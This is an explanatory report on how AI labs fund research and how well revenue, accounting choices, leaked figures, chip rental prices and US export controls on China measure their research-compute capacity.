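Investors bought more than $305 billion of the big groups' bonds in 2026, about twice what Bank of America had expected, and Alphabet announced a separate $85 billion fundraising, according to ANI's *AI debt issuance to top $500 billion by 2026* (2026). The groups' debts are also modest for their size. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generate about $490 billion of operating cash flow a year, while all seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count owe about $800 billion. The Federal Reserve's Barr said he was less worried about direct losses because the boom still relied on a limited amount of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. The AI boom had not yet passed the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, measured by the groups' capital spending and borrowing.

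Barr added that it might do so soon. Borrowing probably can't keep growing at this rate. Debt for advanced computing now makes up nearly a third of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) from American companies outside finance, up from less than 6% three years ago, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). If AI borrowing doubled again and other companies borrowed as much as before, its share of these new bonds would be close to half. Many funds and banks limit how much they lend to one company or industry, so they would probably demand higher interest or stop lending. The largest American banks already have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and related businesses, according to *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (Mint, 2026).

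The Bank of England's view has changed too. In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought AI companies' borrowing might be large enough to help push up interest rates worldwide.

The two leading labs still need much less than investors and lenders are already providing. If OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026, its plan requires another $233 billion over the following four years, or about $58 billion a year. Anthropic would fall short by an average of $55 billion a year if its sales stopped growing, and its cash could cover that shortfall for more than four years. Together the two labs would need $113 billion a year, which is about half of what listings in the United States are raising in 2026 and a sixth of the new debt for AI. Investors could supply that much if raising money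 stays about as easy as it is in 2026. If it becomes harder, OpenAI would be at greater risk than Anthropic because it would need the money much sooner.

The groups are in a stronger position. If Alphabet borrowed another $100 billion at 5%, the annual interest would be less than 3% of its operating cash flow. Its shareholders would probably object before its lenders did.

The weakest borrowers are the smaller companies that build data centres and rent them out. Moody's has warned that some may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. Such problems could limit the labs' research even if the labs have plenty of money. Anthropic has ordered up to $86 billion of computing from Nscale and Lambda, which still have to put the capacity in place. If they couldn't borrow enough, Anthropic would keep most of its money but would have to find the chips elsewhere, probably at a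 higher price.

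## How well do revenue and reported spending measure research capacity?

Revenue is a poor guide to how much a lab spends on research. For every dollar of revenue in 2025, Anthropic spent about $0.90 on research compute, MiniMax $2.70 and Z.ai $6.80, according to spending figures that Epoch AI compiled. A lab's total computing bill is a much better guide, but few companies publish one. Most published spending figures either include a lot besides research compute or leave much of it out.

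### Research compute per dollar of revenue

An outsider who applied Anthropic's ratio to the two Chinese labs would underestimate their spending on research compute. The estimate for MiniMax would be $48 million in the first nine months of 2025, but the company spent $142 million. For Z.ai, it would be $25 million in the first half of the year, but the company spent $183 million.

Z.ai's ratio also depends heavily on which months it covers. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan ($101 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar), according to Atlas' *Revenue & ARR*, a web page that tracks Chinese labs' sales. So Z.ai earned nearly three times as much in the second half as in the first. If its research compute stayed at the first half's level, the full-year ratio was about 3.6, compared with 6.8 for the first half.

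The ratio of compute spending to revenue tends to fall as a lab's sales take off, so a high ratio may mean only that the lab is young. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing of all kinds in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Its 2024 spending was therefore about $2.4 billion, six times its revenue that year. In the first half of 2026, its compute spending was only 0.55 times revenue. Spending on research compute alone fell from about 0.9 times revenue in 2025 to just under 0.4 in the first half of 2026, although Anthropic spent more on it in those six months than in all of 2025.

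Some labs have large budgets and hardly any sales. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion but had no revenue in June 2026, according to an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026). DeepSeek's sales are small, but its cash would let it spend nearly $6 billion a year, including salaries, under the rule used for Larkfield. Under the same rule, OpenAI could spend only about $3 billion a year on research compute, although its revenue is many times DeepSeek's.

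Even when sales pay for research, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers can vary widely between companies. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026, Z.ai 26 cents and MiniMax 18 cents.

Revenue is more useful for judging how long a research budget can last. Investors' money runs out unless they add more, while sales can pay for research year after year. A lab with $5 billion in the bank and growing, profitable sales is better able to keep funding research than one with $5 billion and no customers, even if both spend the same amount this year.

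### A month multiplied by twelve

Most headlines about AI labs' revenue give a run rate. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September 2026, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was $35 billion, according to thezvi's reading of its filing. The run rate was also about twice the year's revenue at the end of 2025, when the figures were $9 billion and $4.6 billion.

Anthropic's run rates were nevertheless fairly accurate for the months they covered. Rolfes lists a run rate of $30 billion in April 2026, $47 billion in late May and an expected $50 billion by the end of June. The filing later showed revenue of $11.6 billion for April through June, or $46 billion at an annual rate.

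A run rate can also be far too low as a forecast for a lab growing this fast. Anthropic began 2026 with a run rate of $9 billion and earned $33.2 billion in the next nine months. In June, Rolfes expected full-year revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion. If revenue only holds at its October rate through December, the total for the year will be about $53 billion.

A run rate can overstate future revenue if customers leave. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to The Korea Times. Losing one of them would remove a large monthly payment that was multiplied by twelve to calculate the run rate.

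Companies also choose what to include in the revenue they report. Z.ai publishes a revenue run rate only for access to its models over the internet, which was about $250 million in March 2026. Atlas estimates $300 million to $500 million for the whole company, but much of the remaining business is installing models on customers' machines, which may not bring in money every year. Alibaba reported 9.0 billion yuan of "AI-related" product revenue for January to March 2026. That comes to $5.4 billion a year at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, more than twice the $2.4 billion in Rhodium's count of Chinese model revenue. Alibaba's figure includes cloud services for training and running AI, so it is a poor measure of what its own models earn.

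### Who counts the cloud company's cut?

Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude through its Amazon cloud account. Amazon bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about $16 of every $100 on average, according to a Reuters calculation reported by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic uses gross booking, so it records the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost. A lab that used net booking would record $84 of revenue and no fee, but would have the same profit and cash.

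Accounting rules allow gross booking when the seller is the main party to the sale, and Anthropic argues that it is because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI, whose own booking is closer to net, has told investors and staff that gross booking inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. According to press reports that Atlas cites, gross booking could have raised OpenAI's run rate in spring 2026 by up to $8 billion, from $25 billion to about $33 billion. Anthropic's $47 billion was 1.9 times OpenAI's reported figure, but perhaps only 1.4 times OpenAI's figure on a gross basis.

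Anthropic's reported revenue includes the fees that cloud companies and other sales partners keep. This made little difference in 2025, when the fees came to only $351 million, or 8% of revenue. But they rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Subtracting the fees would have cut revenue for the first half of 2026 from $16.3 billion to about $13.6 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft handled 48% of sales, or $7.8 billion. If they received all of the fees, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of those sales, twice the share that Amazon and Google kept in 2025.

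Under the deal that Moonshot is negotiating with the American cloud companies, every $100 of K3 sales they make would add at most $30 to Moonshot's revenue. The cloud companies would presumably pay to run the model, so Moonshot could spend nearly all of that $30 on research and salaries. MiniMax, with its 18% margin, would need about $167 of revenue to have $30 left over.

Companies may also book revenue before they receive the cash. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, about a fifth of the year's revenue. Amazon and Google were due to collect 60% of this debt on Anthropic's behalf.

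### What companies book as research

Only about $9 billion of OpenAI's $19 billion research expense in 2025 was for research compute. Counting the whole expense as compute would roughly double the estimate of how many chip-hours OpenAI paid for in research.

Anthropic also records its own use of Claude as research, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Computing that Claude uses to run an experiment on a new model is clearly research compute, but computing it uses to write code for a billing system is not, even if the accounts put both under the same heading. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, so the estimate of $5.9 billion for research in the first half of 2026 includes an unknown amount of spending on ordinary office work.

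Share-based pay will soon make Anthropic's expenses a worse guide to its computing. The company recorded $1.2 billion of it in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Those amounts leave out most of the shares promised to employees, because employees were due to receive them only if the company went public. If Anthropic had gone public on June 30, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once for work already done and another $23.7 billion over the next few years.

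Anthropic went public in November, so its accounts for the last quarter of 2026 should include a charge of this kind. Part of the charge will appear as research expense, because many of the employees are researchers. An outsider who didn't know about the listing could mistake that part for a jump in spending on experiments.

### What capital expenditure includes and omits

Capital expenditure (capex) understates research at labs that rent their compute and overstates it at companies that own theirs. Anthropic spent nearly twelve times as much on research compute as on capex in the first half of 2026. At Alphabet, less than a quarter of this year's planned capex may be for DeepMind's research compute, with the rest going to serving, cloud customers and buildings.

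ByteDance's capex plan would leave out any computing it rents from other companies, in China or abroad. A public company's accounts show at least some of what it rents, but ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts. A ranking of Chinese companies by capex could therefore place ByteDance too low, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

#### When the money leaves and when the chips start work

Companies pay for chips before they can use them. Suppose a company doubles its capex every year, as Alphabet plans to do in 2026, and starts using each chip six months after paying for it. The chips it starts using in any one year would then cost only about 70% of that year's capex. The gap would close if spending levelled off.

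When a lab rents computing capacity, its reported spending lags behind its orders. Anthropic orders much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, but records the expense only as the capacity becomes available. Apart from short-notice purchases, its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 mostly reflects orders from 2025. Its $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027 are a better guide to the coming year.

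A chip owner's reported expenses also depend on how long it assumes its chips will last. If two groups ran the same experiments on the same chips, a group that wrote the chips off over four years would report annual chip costs 50% higher than one that wrote them off over six. A change in the assumed life would also change the expense Alphabet reports for shared AI research, even if DeepMind's research stayed the same.

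#### Tencent's prepayments

Rhodium Group finds that Tencent counts its prepayments for computing in operating cash flow instead of capex. This makes its business look weaker and its investment look smaller than they are. Moving the prepayments to capex would more than double Tencent's operating cash flow for the second quarter of 2026 and nearly double its capex.

Free cash flow is about −$2 billion either way, because the same amount is added to both sides. An outsider can therefore compare a company's free cash flow with other companies' without knowing where it has recorded its prepayments. But free cash flow doesn't show how much the company could put into research, since the prepayments are part of what it has chosen to spend on computing.

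### A $72 billion loss that cost no cash

A simplified example shows how the $72.4 billion charge on Anthropic's convertible notes and similar instruments arose in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion from an investor, who may swap the loan for 1% of the company's shares, also worth $1 billion. A year later the company is worth $200 billion, so the investor can swap the loan for shares worth $2 billion. Accountants therefore raise the company's liability to $2 billion and record a loss of $1 billion.

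When the investor makes the swap, Larkfield hands over shares and pays no cash, so it can still spend as much on research as before. The other shareholders bear the cost, because they now own less of the company.

Anthropic recorded the same kind of charge every year as it became more valuable. The charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Charges of this kind account for $113 billion of the $132.9 billion in losses that Anthropic had accumulated by June 2026. In the half-year with the largest charge, its ordinary business brought in cash and investors put in $65 billion at a much higher valuation.

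If Anthropic's value had collapsed instead, the notes would have lost value and the company would have recorded a gain. But it would have struggled much more to raise money, and the noteholders might have wanted their loans repaid in cash. For a lab with many convertible notes, net profit can therefore move in the opposite direction to funding capacity.

Cash flow can mislead too, when a lab puts off paying a cost. Anthropic has arranged to cover chip rent with $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest compounds instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years at that rate, it would owe $1.54 billion. Its cash flow would look $1 billion better in the first year even though it had used the chips. Anthropic's only debt at the end of September was $6.2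 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon, according to CNN Chile, so the Broadcom notes had not yet increased its cash flow.

### What economists have found about reported research

#### Relabelling for a tax cut

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that gives companies a lower tax rate if they report enough research spending. From 2008, qualifying companies paid 15% tax on profits instead of 25%. Companies with sales above 200 million yuan had to report research spending of at least 3% of sales, medium-sized companies 4% and small ones 6%. A company with sales of 300 million yuan could qualify by reporting 9 million yuan of research spending, but not 8.9 million.

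The researchers used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturing companies a year. An unusually large number of companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax before 2008, began to do this only after they lost that advantage. The pattern is therefore hard to explain by anything except the tax cut.

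Some of the extra research was real, but some was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounts treated research as part of administrative expenses, so a company could move office costs into research without faking invoices. At the threshold, large companies' other administrative expenses fell by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Chen and colleagues modelled how companies respond to the programme and estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research. They acknowledge that some companies may really have moved money from administration to research, or begun to count research they had previously missed.

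Taking 24% off the research spending of Z.ai or MiniMax would be a mistake. Z.ai would have needed only about 22 million yuan of research spending to pass a 3% threshold on its 2025 sales, and it spent roughly sixty times that on research compute in half a year. Both companies were also losing money, so a lower tax on profits was worth nothing to them at the time. A profitable group such as Tencent has more to gain from a research tax break, and because it has many products, it has more expenses that it could plausibly call research.

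American companies can also have a tax reason to report more research. In *Non-reporting of R&D and Software*, a technical note for the US Census Bureau, Bessen (2026) raises the possibility that large companies relabel expenses as research to earn bigger research tax credits. This is a reason to check the accounts, but it isn't evidence that AI labs have done it.

Labs that want to impress investors have another reason to book computing as research, since research costs don't lower gross margin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divides the cost of its shared pool of chips between research and serving. If it had booked $1 billion of serving cost as research in the first half of 2026, its real gross margin would have been 79% instead of 85%, and its real spending on research compute would have been $1 billion lower than reported. Nothing in the published figures suggests that it did this.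 Total compute spending is harder to manipulate than the split, because an auditor can check it against the chip owners' bills.

#### Companies that report nothing

A company that leaves research spending out of its accounts may still do research. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, found that 10.5% of such companies applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported spending exactly zero. Companies with patents but no reported research also became more likely to report some after outside events forced them to change auditors, which suggests that they had already been doing at least part of that research.

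Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Mismeasuring innovation around the world* found that, among patent-holding companies in 29 countries, those that reported no research spending averaged 23.7 patents a year, compared with 25.7 for those that reported some. *Deleting unreported innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of handling missing spending figures and found that excluding companies that don't report, or counting their spending as zero, can bias a study's results.

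The warning applies strongly to frontier AI. DeepSeek has published no yearly research budget, ByteDance publishes no accounts, and Tencent doesn't report separate figures for its Hunyuan models. A table built only from disclosed research spending would include Z.ai and leave out all three, although each can probably spend more than Z.ai. For these companies, a rough estimate with a wide range is better than a blank.

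Koh and Reeb's percentages themselves don't apply to AI labs. About nine in ten of the companies without reported research in their study received no patents, and many may have done no research. Outsiders know that AI labs do research because they can use the resulting models. Patents are also a poor measure of research at labs that publish their methods or keep them secret.

### How accurate were the leaks?

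Anthropic's filing provides a rare chance to check leaked figures, because the press had reported many of the same amounts before the company published them. The table compares the leaked and published figures. The 2025 accounts are audited, but the 2026 accounts are not.

| US$ billion | Leaked or implied by leaks | Filing | Error in the leak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.59 | −2% |
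| Revenue, Jan–Mar 2026 | 4.8 | 4.73 | +1% |
| Revenue, Jul–Sep 2026 | 16.8 | 16.96 | −1% |
| Computing, 2025 | 6.8 | 7.33 | −7% |
| Total expenses, 2025 | 9.7 | 12.65 | −23% |
| Adjusted operating profit, Jul–Sep 2026 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −26% |
| Adjusted operating profit, Apr–Jun 2026 (projection) | 0.56 | 2.2 | −75% |

The leaks were very accurate on revenue, fairly accurate on computing and inaccurate on profit. Profit is a small difference between large revenue and large costs, so a modest error in either can produce a proportionally much larger error in profit. The projection for April to June was also made before the quarter ended, when Anthropic was growing faster than it had expected.

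The $2.95 billion gap in total expenses for 2025 probably comes mostly from different definitions. Epoch AI calculated its total from a reported loss before interest, tax and depreciation, and companies often exclude share-based pay from that measure too. Anthropic's share-based pay was $1.2 billion, which would explain about 40% of the gap. Depreciation and other non-cash charges may explain more of it. Non-computing costs, including staff, were $2.9 billion according to the leaks, but the filing implies $5.3 billion.

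Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. This is the most important figure for judging research capacity, but also the hardest to check, because the published figures don't fully split computing between training and serving. If the leaked serving cost of $2.7 billion was right, research compute was about $4.6 billion, 13% more than the reported figure. If serving cost more than that, the $4.1 billion could be exactly right. Either way, research compute was about as large as revenue, so the 0.9 ratio of research compute to revenue is at least roughly correct.

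Outsiders sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from accurate leaked figures. In June 2026, Rolfes inferred gross margins of 29% and 44% from leaked figures showing that Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. Judging by the later filing, the 71-cent figure was right. But most of the computing was for research, which doesn't count against gross margin, and the actual margin for the half-year was about 85%. The error made Anthropic's business seem able to fund far less research than it could.

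Press reports can also confuse a total with a yearly amount. In September, Reuters obtained the confidential prospectus and reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in coming year". That figure was almost certainly the total of contracts lasting many years. In November, after the company had signed more contracts, only $70.7 billion was due within twelve months.

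This record gives some support to the leaked projections about OpenAI. OpenAI's expected computing budget for 2026 is probably more accurate than its expected cash burn, which is again a difference between two large numbers. But the record comes only from Anthropic's leaks, which were mostly about periods that had ended or nearly ended, so OpenAI's projections for 2028 or 2030 deserve much less trust.

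### Which figures are most useful?

If research compute makes up a similar share of a published figure at different companies, an outsider can estimate research compute from that figure. The table uses filed totals for Anthropic and leaked totals for OpenAI.

| Company and period | Research compute per dollar of revenue | Share of computing bill | Share of total expenses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $0.70 | 53% | 26% |
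| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.90 | 56% | 32% |
| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | $0.40 | 66% | 35% |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | $2.70 | 79% | 45% |
| Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 | $6.80 | 95% | 59% |

Research compute per dollar of revenue varies almost nineteenfold (before rounding), while research's share of the computing bill varies less than twofold. Assuming that 70% of the computing bill went to research gives an estimate within a third of the correct figure in all five cases. This is a rough rule from four labs, and it wouldn't work for a technology group, whose computing also runs search engines, advertising or a cloud business.

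The ranking below puts the figures in order of how much they help an outsider estimate funding capacity, and not only current research compute.

| Rank | Figure | Reason for its place |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Cash from the business before research compute, together with cash in hand | Covers everything in funding capacity except new outside money, but outsiders must judge how much of the cash a company can use in a year |
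| 2 | Research compute | Shows an amount that the company has already managed to pay, but not how much more it could spend |
| 3 | Total computing bill | Allows a fair estimate of a lab's research compute, though it includes serving |
| 4 | Purchase commitments due within a year | Show how much computing a lab must soon pay for, but include serving, and the lab can cancel some of them |
| 5 | Research expense | Includes pay and work on other products; research compute was less than half of OpenAI's |
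| 6 | Revenue earned over a year | Says little about the size of a research budget, but leaks of it are accurate and it helps in judging how long the budget can last |
| 7 | Revenue run rate | Has the same weakness as revenue, and companies calculate it differently |
| 8 | Capital expenditure | Was a twelfth of research compute at Anthropic and may be more than four times research compute at Alphabet |
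| 9 | Net profit or loss | Can get worse because investors value the lab more highly |

These measures rank differently for some companies. Revenue would rank higher for a mature lab with steady margins, because it would track the cash available for research more closely. Capex would be more useful for a group that reported how much of its computing goes to its own lab, but none of the large groups reports this. For a lab with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, cash in hand is almost the only figure that matters.

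## How much computing does the same money buy in different countries?

The same budget can buy several times as much computing in one country as in another. The United States bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, and Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese AI chips cost two to four times as much per unit of computing as imported ones. Chinese labs make up for part of this disadvantage by learning from the leading labs. Labs in France, Canada and South Korea can buy the same chips as American labs, so the price they pay depends more on the size of their order and the terms they can get.

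### The price of an hour of computing

The cost of an hour on an AI chip depends on the price of the chip and its data centre, how long they last, electricity costs, how much of the time the chip is in use, and how well the lab can bargain.

Take a data centre full of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A 50-megawatt site holds about 24,000 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), so a gigawatt would hold about 480,000. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, each chip costs $79,000, including its share of the building. Spread over five years, that is $1.81 an hour. Each chip's share of the power is about 2.1 kilowatts, which adds 17 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the owner pays:

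> ($1.81 + $0.17) ÷ 2.5 = $0.79 per H100-equivalent hour

Interest, repairs and staff would add to this. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | US$ per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---:|
| Example as above | 0.79 |
| Electricity costs 20 cents instead of 8 | 0.89 |
| Chips work 70% of the time | 1.10 |
| Chips last three years instead of five | 1.27 |
| Lab rents at the price Google pays SpaceX | 4.58 |

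Electricity makes up only 8% of the cost, so expensive power puts a country at less of a disadvantage than idle chips or short chip lifetimes do.

Labs also get different amounts of work from an hour of computing. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a lab at the top of that range gets more than twice as much from each hour as one at the bottom.

The terms labs get when they rent chips depend heavily on their bargaining power. In July 2026 an H100 rented for between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). The biggest labs sign four- or five-year contracts, rent tens of thousands of chips at once and help design the site. Smaller labs usually sign for one to three years. SemiAnalysis reports that as chips ran short, some smaller labs agreed to longer contracts and paid more than 20% of the price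 in advance.

Owning chips costs less per hour than renting them but takes more money at the start. With $1 billion, a lab could buy about 32,000 H100-equivalents at the example's prices and use them for five years, or rent 57,000 for one year at $2 an hour. A lab that wants to catch up quickly on a small budget may do better to rent, even though it won't own any of the chips at the end of the year.

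### Rental prices in 2026

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which also helps labs find chips to rent. A billion dollars would have rented about 67,000 H100s for a year at the October price and about 49,000 at the March price.

Short-notice prices for the H100 and the newer B200 moved differently, falling to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and starting to recover in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that the B200 reached $6.11 an hour on May 30 and dropped to $4.22 within about three weeks. By October, the B200 cost more than twice as much as in January. The H100 had risen by 35% according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock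 Ticks Higher Overnight*, or by 54% according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, though both cite the same data. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The $2 an hour that analysts use for past training runs is probably too low for a lab signing a contract now.

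Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 then fell 10% in November, according to a SemiAnalysis post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. An executive told The Information that some multi-year rents had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. At one event for trading computing contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

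A 10% fall lets a fixed budget buy 11% more computing, but frontier labs may not get the discount. Elon Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast links, the kind a big training run needs. Musk's SpaceX rents out such blocks, so he has a reason to say their price is rising, but he was also asking to rent chips himself. SpaceX's prices fit his account. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that the company cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Google's much larger contract already worked out at about $11.50 per chip.

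A lab with a multi-year contract keeps paying the agreed price when market prices change. Price swings matter most to labs that have just raised money and still have to find chips.

### What computing costs inside China

Goldman Sachs's estimate dates from July 2026. Chinese chips cost two to four times as much per unit of computing as imported ones and deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt, according to udn's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). Applying both ranges to the worked example raises the cost from $0.79 to between $1.67 and $3.56 per H100-equivalent hour. Goldman still expects Chinese chips to make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026.

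Buying Nvidia chips inside China is expensive too. In September 2026 a seller offered a server with eight H100s for 3.4 million yuan, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $63,000 per chip. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 for each of its GB300s, which are roughly two and a half times as fast as H100s. SMM warns that one offer is weak evidence of prices across the whole market.

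H100s are cheap to rent in China. The highest rent for an H100 server in the Shanghai region was 85,000 yuan a month, or about $2.20 per chip-hour, which is less than SemiAnalysis' March price. But these deals are small. One company wanted at most ten H200 servers, or 80 chips. Renters also worry about where the chips came from. A leading cloud company would rent only from owners who could show a customs declaration and proof of ownership, according to SMM's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*.

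### Export controls and chips rented abroad

The United States has required licences for shipping H100s to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began judging licence applications for certain chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

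Many Chinese companies instead rented Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. The controls on shipments didn't stop this because the chips never entered China. In May, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But they could still rent chips in data centres owned by others.

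A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips abroad. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that will give Chinese companies access to more computing than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

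The limit of 750 H100s still allows useful work. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, though repeating Grok 4's would take 37 years. The rule also exempts recommender systems, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to recommend videos on TikTok.

#### Z.ai and Moonshot

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing for training and prefers foreign providers. If it lost all its computing abroad, it would expect twelve months or more between major releases instead of six, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing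 in Europe.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and one source said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule isn't the only cause of the delay, because American labs had already slowed the work by making it harder for Z.ai to train on their models' answers.

#### Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance

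Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion at Reuters' rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If it moved 15 billion yuan and Chinese chips cost two to four times as much per unit of computing, the 30 billion yuan would buy 25% to 38% less computing.

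Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad, and is moving part of that money to its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Hindustan Times reports that none of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

The rule is just over two weeks old, so these are plans and fears rather than measured effects. BIS will judge licence requests case by case, and the effects would be smaller if it granted many.

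### Why some money cannot buy training

Labs training frontier models in China often can't get the computing they want by paying more, even though companies facing higher prices normally can. A law-abiding foreign data centre won't rent 10,000 Nvidia chips to a Chinese lab without a licence, however much the lab offers.

Chinese chips are legal to buy, but factories can't make enough of them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding its output. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered those designers towards much older production methods. Until output grows, a lab that bids more for Huawei chips mostly takes them from another Chinese buyer. Goldman found that Chinese customers were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were scarce.

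A lab also cannot easily assemble a training cluster from many small rentals, because the chips in a large run exchange data constantly and need fast links. Ten servers in one city add little to ten in another. Chinese chips also have to work together reliably for long periods. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether they can do so at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

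Tencent's plans fit this explanation. One source expects its total spending to fall in 2027, although it would need to spend more to get the same computing from Chinese chips. Its negative free cash flow may also contribute to the expected fall.

Labs elsewhere can also face shortages, but these are usually temporary. SemiAnalysis reports that in spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open by August or September. A European or Korean lab with money had to wait several months or pay a premium, whereas a Chinese lab can't count on getting the chips even if it waits.

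### Cheaper power and engineers

China has advantages that a budget in dollars doesn't show. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* cites the country's millions of science and engineering graduates and its spare grid capacity.

Cheap power can't make up for inefficient chips. Even with free electricity, Chinese chips in the worked example would cost $1.45 to $2.89 per H100-equivalent hour, far above $0.79. Spare grid capacity may help more by letting companies open data centres sooner, although SMM doubts that grid construction can keep pace with demand for computing.

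Lower pay for engineers is a reason to adjust some of the figures for purchasing power. A purchasing-power conversion replaces the market exchange rate with one at which the same goods and services cost the same in both countries. If Chinese staff cost half as much as equally good American staff, the $72 million that Z.ai spent on staff in the first half of 2025 would have paid for $144 million of work at American prices. Its total expenses of $312 million would then be equivalent to $384 million, or 23% more.

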